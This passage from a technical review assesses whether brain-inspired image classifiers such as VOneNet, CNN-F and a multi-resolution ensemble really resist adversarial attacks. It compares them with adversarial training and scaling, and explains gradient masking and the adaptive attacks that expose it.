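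The evidence that people are less sensitive than ordinary networks is much stronger. In the experiment with two wrong categories, at 2/255, people chose the picture that the attack predicted 52% of the time, while the same outside network did so 85.3% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the network's shift from chance was roughly 18 times as large. Both faced a transferred attack, so this comparison is fairer than one with a white-box attack. Inattentive participants, who choose at random, probably account for a little of the difference.

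The gap between people and networks is much smaller when the networks are adversarially trained. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with a robust ResNet-50 needed about twice the L2 budget to mislead people as often as they misled a second copy of that network, trained from a different random start. The human advantage that the biological remedies have to explain is therefore real, but most of it is over networks not trained against attacks.

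## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. If PGD fails to fool a network, either the network is robust or PGD followed a misleading gradient. The second case is called gradient masking. It is a particular risk with brain-inspired networks because many of them contain random noise, feedback loops or abrupt switches, which can make the gradient misleading without making the network much harder to fool.

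### How the gradient goes wrong

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to attack defences that have any of these features.

Noise makes the gradient different every time the network runs. Suppose that raising one colour value really increases the loss with a slope of 0.1, but noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement then has the right sign only 54% of the time. The remedy is to run the network n times on the same image and average the results:

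estimated gradient = (gradient from run 1 + … + gradient from run n) ÷ n

With 100 runs, the error shrinks to 0.1 and the sign is right 84% of the time.

Backpropagation through a loop multiplies together the slopes from every pass. If each of 50 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Slopes above 1 can make the gradient too large to use. Some defences repeatedly adjust an image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues attack these by searching only among images that the adjustment would leave unchanged, so the attack doesn't need a gradient through the loop.

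Abrupt operations cause a different problem for the attacker. Rounding each colour value to one of eight levels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the value usually doesn't change the result. The attacker can use the real operation to compute the network's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the operation changes the image only slightly, the approximation can return the image unchanged. Each gradient is then a little wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it can still succeed.

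### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, despite having less information.
- Random changes within the budget fool the network when a gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
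- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

VOneNet, the network with a model of V1 at the front, does well on the fourth check, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the budget rose to 4/255. But a defence can mask its gradient without showing any of the signs on the list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list as proof of robustness, though it is not conclusive. The warning concerns defences that add noise to the network, as VOneNet does.

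The record of published defences gives good reason to doubt that the gains survive stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven masked the gradient. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used generative models to clean the image. Under attack, PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Defense-GAN kept 55% on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues attribute the 55% to imperfections in the generative model that hampered the attack, and say the principle behind the defence gives no protection. They found no sign that adversarial training masked the gradient, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

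By 2020, nearly every new defence was tested with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. These included a generative classifier and a network that silences all but the most active units in each layer. The original tests had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so passing a standard test such as AutoAttack is not enough to show that a defence is robust. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training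 alone.

### VOneNet at the usual budget

Su and Kempe retested VOneNet's front end on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, eight times the larger L∞ limit in the original experiments. They substituted it for the first layer of a small network with three convolutional layers. Their PGD attack averaged ten gradients at each step.

They also tried replacing the V1 model with a *scattering transform*, a fixed set of filters that compares the image with small wave patterns, called wavelets, of several sizes and angles. It keeps the strength of each response, discards the exact position of the waves, and averages over small regions, then repeats these steps on the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 243 maps of 8 by 8 values. The filters are defined mathematically, without recordings from monkeys. Su and Kempe tuned only the strength of the noise they added afterwards, which was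 the same for every unit.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model, no noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.15 | 50.8% | 26.4% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

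Under PGD, the V1 model's accuracy fell to 9.5%. Random guessing would score 10% under any attack, so this is very little protection, though an ordinary network's accuracy would fall to zero. VOneNet therefore rivals adversarial training only against small perturbations.

Wavelets with plain noise kept more than twice as much accuracy as the V1 model, which is strong evidence that copying V1 in detail is unnecessary. They were still worse than adversarial training. With noise of 0.1, the wavelet network was almost as accurate on clean images as the adversarially trained one, but 11 points less accurate under PGD. When Su and Kempe added noise, the wavelet network also lost 20 points or more on clean images.

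Su and Kempe conclude that the V1 model works only as a whole. Accuracy under PGD fell below 1% when they removed the noise, replaced the Gabor filters with fixed random ones, or used simpler noise. But the simpler noise was also weaker. For a unit with a response of 1, their settings imply that the neuron-like noise has a variance of about 3.4. The first simplified version has a variance of 1, and the plain noise they tried with the V1 model never had a variance above 0.12. So we can't tell from their experiment whether the V1 model needs neuron-like noise or just more noise.

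### Why AutoAttack gave higher scores

AutoAttack should be harder to withstand than PGD because it combines several attacks. The standard version runs two kinds of AutoPGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network; and Square, which uses random search. In Su and Kempe's experiment, AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than PGD did. But the noisy networks in the table were 17 to 19 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

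The obvious explanation would be that AutoAttack did not average its gradients. However, Su and Kempe's appendix says that they used its "rand" version, which averages gradients for networks with internal noise. (This version runs only two kinds of AutoPGD, so the noisy networks did not face Square either.)

A fault in AutoAttack is a more likely cause. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that the program accepts a perturbed image as soon as it fools the network once. If an image fools a noisy network only 40% of the time, AutoAttack can still accept it, but the network will classify it correctly 60% of the time when tested again with new noise. A better attack would keep changing the image until it fooled the network almost every time.

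The paper corrected this by classifying each candidate image 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. It tested the correction on networks that use a diffusion model to clean the image. For one of these networks, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 57.8% to 46.9%, close to the 48.6% under PGD with ten averaged gradients. The corrected version was not run on Su and Kempe's networks in these experiments. The gap between AutoAttack and PGD was larger for those networks, so the fault may not explain all of it. Either way, the lower PGD figures are the better estimates, because accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

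Other work on diffusion models found the same pattern. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that PGD with averaged gradients generally beat AutoAttack at 8/255, and that its lead grew as the defence added more noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) warns that an image that fools the network once may not fool it most of the time. Better attacks greatly lowered some published results. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, the accuracy of the GDMP method fell from a claimed 90.1% to 41.0%.

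Noise can still provide real protection, because an attacker does not know what the next random draw will be. In the same paper, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 16.8% when the attacker was given the exact random numbers the defence would use, so most of that defence's robustness came from unpredictability. Unpredictability helps less if the attacker can try again. If a network correctly classifies a perturbed image 70% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is under 3%.

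Randomized smoothing, a more reliable way to use noise, trains a network on noisy images, then combines its predictions for many noisy copies of each new image, often about a thousand. This gives a mathematical guarantee, which holds with high probability, that image changes below a certain size won't alter the combined prediction. VOneNet predicts from a single draw of noise and has no such guarantee.

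### Attacks on networks with feedback

CNN-F, the network that checks its answer by generating features, has a loop, and its rectification and pooling change abruptly when the feedback changes sign. Huang and colleagues tried to change either its first-pass answer or its answer at the end of the loop. They used PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by randomly changing the image and observing the output. All the networks in this table had adversarial training, and the attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

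| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD on the whole loop | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA on the whole loop | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

An attack on the whole loop targets the network's actual answer, so it should be at least as strong as an attack on the first pass. With PGD, it was slightly weaker, and 6 points weaker when CNN-F averaged its answers. Huang and colleagues say this is because they had to approximate the gradient of the abrupt operations and because unrolling the loop made the network several times deeper. Both are standard causes of gradient masking.

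The SPSA results support the same conclusion. On the plain network, PGD, which uses the exact gradient, reduced accuracy to 42.3%, while SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes, reduced it only to 66.6%, a gap of 24 points. On CNN-F's whole loop, the gap was only 2 to 4 points, so the exact gradient was not much more useful than the estimate. SPSA also lowered accuracy far more on the whole loop than on the plain network, so the feedback seems to have made the final answer easier to change.

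CNN-F's lead of 6.6 points is uncertain because Huang and colleagues compared the lowest score from any one attack, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds. Counted that way, CNN-F's accuracy would be about 49% if first-pass PGD and whole-loop SPSA succeeded on the same images, and about 22% if they succeeded on entirely different ones. The same calculation gives 30% to 42% for the plain network. CNN-F could therefore be better or worse than the plain network, because the overlap between attacks can't be worked out from the published averages.

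Some of CNN-F's other settings widened the difference between the two PGD attacks. In one version, accuracy was 44.6% when PGD targeted the first pass and 68.8% when it targeted the whole loop, almost the same as under SPSA on the whole loop. Huang and colleagues suggest that users might prefer such settings if attackers cannot see the network's intermediate answers. But an attacker who has the weights can compute those answers, and choosing settings by their score against a weak attack favors those that mask gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, where the network made only one round of corrections, it was just 1 to 2 points more accurate than the plain adversarially trained network.

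Predify, which adds predictive feedback to a trained classifier, had a more limited test. Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly after every update, then ran only targeted attacks. The selection was meant to keep ordinary changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, but it also excluded every photograph on which the updates made the answer unstable. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the label the attacker chose. If that label was "volcano" and the network calls a dog a cat, the attack counts as a failure even though the network is wrong. The results therefore don't measure robust accuracy.

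More updates also make the unrolled network deeper, so gradient attacks may succeed less often partly because the gradient becomes less useful. Choksi and colleagues also ran an attack that avoids this problem because it needs only the network's final label, testing it on 100 photographs and one of their two networks. These attacks generally became less successful with more updates, but the trend reversed for a few budgets. The evidence suggests a small benefit against some attacks, but it doesn't show how the network would do against an untargeted attack on the whole loop.

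Greco and colleagues tested the networks they trained with feedback and dropout only against a transferred FGSM attack. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises against ever using FGSM as the only attack. A network can learn to make its gradient point the wrong way near each image, so FGSM's single step fails even though the nearby errors remain. Transferred attacks avoid this problem but are usually weaker. A convincing test would run PGD through all ten time steps and compare the result with that of a black-box attack.

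The tests of blur training and developmental training used small perturbation budgets, which is a separate weakness from gradient masking. The gradients in those tests may have been accurate, but VOneNet's results show that a good score at a small budget may not carry over to the usual one.

### An ensemble inspired by eye movements

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes the most ambitious recent claim for a biologically inspired defence. The defence is inspired by human eye movements. Tiny movements (microsaccades) constantly shift the image on the retina, and larger ones change which parts of a scene look sharp. The brain therefore recognises an object from a stream of slightly different views, while an ordinary network receives one fixed picture.

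To imitate this, they copied each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. They added noise to the copies, shifted them by up to three pixels, and slightly altered their contrast and colour. The network, a ResNet-152, received all four copies at once.

They also used the network's earlier layers as extra classifiers. An attack that made the final layer see a car instead of a dog usually left the middle layers still seeing a dog. A simple average of the layers' scores would not make good use of this, because one badly fooled layer can outweigh the rest. Suppose three layers give these scores:

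| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C (fooled) | 0 | 20 |

The averages are 1.3 for "dog" and 7 for "car". Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use a rule called CrossMax, which first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. This gives 0, 0 and −20 for "dog" and −1, −2 and 0 for "car". It then subtracts each category's highest remaining score, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes each category's middle or third-highest value instead of the average. The middle values are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

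"Ensemble everything everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The best entries in the RobustBench ranking at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. With some adversarial training, its scores rose to 78% and 51%, which would have been records on both data sets.

The results called for caution, partly because the CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images and so had a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The attack was also the "rand" version of AutoAttack. For a simpler version of the defence, the published results list 21.9% accuracy after the second attack but 41.4% as the final score. This gap would be expected if the network misclassified many images once but classified them correctly when tested again with new noise.

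In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence using its public code. They first plotted how the loss changed as they moved away from an image. The plot was full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers fixed the random numbers. They then retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that a network was robust.

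Their own attack combined standard methods. The most important step was to replace CrossMax with a simple average while computing the perturbation, then apply that perturbation to the real defence. CrossMax makes the gradient less useful to an attacker because the layer that supplies the deciding score changes during the attack. Each row in this table adds to the attack in the row above, except that PGD replaces AutoAttack.

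| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures are also approximate because they come from 100 images and ten runs, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger models behind the 72% claim because the models' code and weights were not public.

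Zhang and colleagues first reported accuracy near zero because their attack also contained an error, which Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After four rounds the perturbation had reached about 31/255, and it could eventually reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error, and the table gives the corrected results. They now recommend saving the perturbed images and checking them with a separate program.

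Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and found a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the public version's 14%, but less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Some robustness therefore survives, as it did for VOneNet.

Fort argues that part of the remaining failure should not count against the defence. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images altered by successful attacks and a short list of categories. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. If a perturbation changes what people see, a network that changes its answer is behaving as a person would. But two images from a low-resolution data set, with a restricted choice of answers, are weak evidence that this happens often. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations resembled the new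 category and others did not.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network is robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can interpret. Their own defence is a counterexample, because small perturbations still defeat it most of the time even though an unlimited attack can turn a blank image into something that looks like a cat.

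## Whether adversarial training and scale close the gap without biology

Adversarial training, which is not inspired by the brain, has withstood stronger attacks better than any other defence. It corrects a network's mistakes on perturbed images during training, which can make an ordinary feedforward network much more robust. For common corruptions, the main non-biological remedy is scale, meaning larger networks and far more training images.

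### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a *min-max* problem:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation that does the most harm to the current network. The minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, one loop runs inside the other. For each batch of images, the program:

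1. holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on every image, typically for 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255;
2. holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the correct labels;
3. moves to the next batch and computes new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

A linear classifier shows how adversarial training discourages non-robust features. Suppose that one pixel is 0.02 brighter than average in cat photographs and 0.02 darker in dog photographs. On clean images, each unit of weight on that pixel adds 0.02 to the score for the correct answer. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can turn that gain into a loss of 0.011, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A pixel with a difference of 0.2 would still contribute 0.169 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore removes some real evidence,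 which helps explain why accuracy on clean images falls.

Adversarial training depends on the inner loop finding perturbations close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other gradient-based attack.

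The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 46% in their own tests, and RobustBench lists it at 44.0% under AutoAttack.

### The cost of robustness

Running an attack at every training step adds a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole. The finished network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size, unlike a classifier that has to generate or clean images.

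Robust networks also make more mistakes on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained networks in RobustBench with ordinary networks. The last column of this table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, using only pairs of networks with exactly the same architecture. The other columns describe the top networks in the rankings, as of April 2026 for the two L∞ tests on CIFAR and July 2026 for the rest.

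| Test and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network on clean images | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The L2 and ImageNet figures may be slightly too high. Both networks use MeanSparse, an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's features. Attacks adapted to MeanSparse lowered its scores by 2.2 and 2.5 points on the other two tests.

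Some newer designs lose less accuracy on clean images. One entry in the RobustBench ranking combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. It correctly classifies 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images when they are clean and 69.7% under attack. The ordinary network at the bottom of the same ranking scores 94.8% on clean images and zero under attack.

### Records and the biological alternatives

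The best published ImageNet result, 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, is higher than the one in the table. Wang and colleagues reached it with a billion-parameter transformer trained on about a billion web images. The previous record was 59.6%. Their network does not appear at the top of the ranking Bunzel used, and the newest models in RobustBench date from 2024, so the rankings may be out of date.

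Wang and colleagues made training on this scale practical by starting with small images and a one-step attack, then finishing with a short period of full-sized images and a three-step attack. In tests on a smaller transformer, shrinking the early images to half their width cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

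The CIFAR-10 ranking includes no network with a V1 front end or predictive feedback, so it allows no exact comparison with the biologically inspired models. At the same budget of 8/255, the V1 model scored 9.5% in Su and Kempe's PGD test, wavelets with noise scored 24.0%, and CNN-F, which also used adversarial training, scored 48.9%. All are far below the record of 73.7%, though part of the difference comes from network size and training data, since Su and Kempe's own small adversarially trained network reached only 31.5%.

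### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record and estimated how much more computing power could achieve. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B, E, α and β describe how a whole family of networks improves, unlike the weights, which are found by training each network. In the full formula, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

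The results also show that, with good synthetic images, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3.6 times as large and train it on about 2.7 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues used such calculations to match the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their own record took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

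The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. The paper estimates that people also score about 90% on these images, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match them. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the record, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The prediction is very uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and a better training method could change it. Still, it suggests that simply scaling up the current method is an unpromising way to match people.

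Human accuracy is below 100% because some of the perturbations change what the picture shows. In a small experiment, people looked at images that had fooled the record network, including a picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A fair target for networks is therefore closer to 90%, which leaves a gap of about 16 points.

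The 90% is people's accuracy under a transfer attack, however, and a perturbation designed for people might lower it.

Generative models have contributed to these records, though not in the way supporters of the biological approach propose. The top ten CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench each use 20 million to 300 million synthetic training images. The generator provides varied examples during training, but the finished network never compares its answer with a generated image.

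### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. The large transformer of Wang and colleagues trained only against L∞ attacks, and its scores under three kinds of attack were uneven:

| Attack on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.9% |
| L∞, budget 4/255 | 71.0% |
| L2, budget 2 | 70.4% |
| L1, budget 75 | 46.7% |

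An L1 budget of 75 allows an attacker to turn 25 pixels from black to white. L∞ training never includes such concentrated changes, because no colour value can move by more than 4 levels. Even so, the 46.7% result was about 13 points better than the previous best for a network trained only against L∞ attacks, so scale improved transfer too.

The network's design also affects how well robustness transfers to kinds of attack not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first stage of several networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This made the networks more robust to the attacks used in training, and improved robustness to other kinds even more.

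Networks trained to resist small perturbations can perform worse on large, visible changes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* tested five ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training and found that stronger training made them more vulnerable to random image damage. Turning the image by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. But Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped with noise and blur on CIFAR-10, so the effect depends on the data and the type of damage.

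However, the same training made the networks choose shape over texture more often, as people do. A network can therefore share this preference and still perform poorly on damaged images.

### Adding biology to adversarial training

If a biological component and adversarial training fix different problems, their benefits should add up. There is little sound evidence that they add up under adversarial attack, and two entries in the RobustBench ranking suggest that the apparent gains can be misleading.

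One model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, uses *k-winners-take-all*, a rule that silences all but the most active units in a layer, much as competing neurons can suppress one another. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 0.16%, while several adversarially trained ResNet-18s without the rule score above 50% on the same list. The rule's abrupt switching probably also hid the gradient from the inner loop that generates perturbations during training, so the network learned to resist only weak ones.

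The other entry adds a block whose activity evolves towards a stable state, which resembles recurrent processing. Adding the block to an adversarially trained network raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.6% to 71.3%. But when researchers computed perturbations on the original network and applied them to the modified one, its accuracy was only 64.2%, slightly worse than the original's. The extra processing had made the standard attack less effective without making the network more robust.

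These cases fit the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that adding a defence to adversarial training often makes the result worse. CNN-F's lead over adversarial training alone is uncertain because it may reflect gradient masking. A useful test would be to train the same network with and without the biological part, give both versions the same computing budget, and attack each with a method designed for it.

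The benefits seem to combine more easily for corruptions, where the test doesn't rely on gradients that could be misleading. Predify's feedback lowered the mean corruption error of an EfficientNet that already resisted corruptions well, although the feedback settings had been tuned on noise.

### Larger data sets and visible damage

The strongest results for scale are on common corruptions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including noise, blur, sketches and silhouettes. Training on more images had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images came much closer to people than those trained on ImageNet's usual set of about 1.3 million. A transformer trained on 14 million images had higher average accuracy than people.

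People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, so they might have done better with more time. The type of training mattered less than the choice of training images. Three networks that learned without labels did unusually well on noise and low contrast, but ordinary networks trained on similarly altered images did just as well.

The models still made mistakes on different images from people. To measure this, the study used *error consistency*:

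error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a network agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 95% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% of images. The consistency score counts only agreement above that level, so an observed agreement of 92% would score only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Larger training sets often increased consistency with people, but even the best models remained well below the consistency between two people. A network can therefore classify damaged images with high accuracy without seeing them as a person does.

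Newer models also benefit from scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correct answers that each model lost when the images changed. The tests included ImageNet-C, artistic pictures, pasted objects and coloured geometric masks. On average, this share fell by about 3 points with ten times as much training data, and by about 13 points with a model ten times as large. These effects overlap, because larger models usually train on more data.

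DINOv2, a family of models that learn from unlabelled photographs, had the best result on ImageNet-C, a loss of 9.6%. Dapello and colleagues' figures correspond to a loss of about 49% for ResNet-50 and about 44% for its VOneNet version. This rough comparison suggests that modern training has improved robustness to corruptions far more than a fixed model of V1 has.

The amount of training data alone does not explain this. Zimmerli and colleagues found that SigLIP models came close to DINOv2's best overall result but did not match it, despite being trained on about 155 times as many images. DINOv2 was trained on more carefully selected images. Many CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict.

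People still had an advantage on some unfamiliar changes. Six people identified ten easy categories through coloured geometric masks with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the tested models' accuracy fell sharply. Training a ResNet-50 on such masks helped it handle new mask shapes but not new colours.

### Why scale does less against attacks

That study's title refers to adversarial robustness, but the image changes it tested were visible and its attacks did not use gradients. Its results therefore provide little evidence about small perturbations computed against a particular network.

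The noise formula of Ford and colleagues helps explain why the two problems respond so differently to scale. Suppose better training reduces a network's error rate in Gaussian noise from 1% to 0.1%. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image rises only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, so after a tenfold drop in errors, an attacker needs a perturbation only a third larger. A network can therefore become very reliable on average while errors remain within an attacker's reach.

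Scale can help against attacks when the network also trains on them, as the ImageNet record shows. Hesse and colleagues found that without adversarial training, more data can make transformers easier to attack.

Models that combine images and language have the same weakness. CLIP was trained on a very large collection of captioned web images, but small perturbations can still fool it. Salvatore and colleagues altered random noise until its CLIP similarity to "a photo of a cat" was at least 0.6, whereas real photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a matching description of this kind.

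Adversarial perturbations also disrupt multimodal agents, which use both images and text to carry out tasks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes research in which these perturbations interfered with how the agents located things in images and used software tools.

The vulnerability of the leading commercial models is harder to measure because their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers must rely on transfer and black-box attacks. These attacks can prove that a weakness exists, but when they fail, someone with the weights might still find a perturbation that works.
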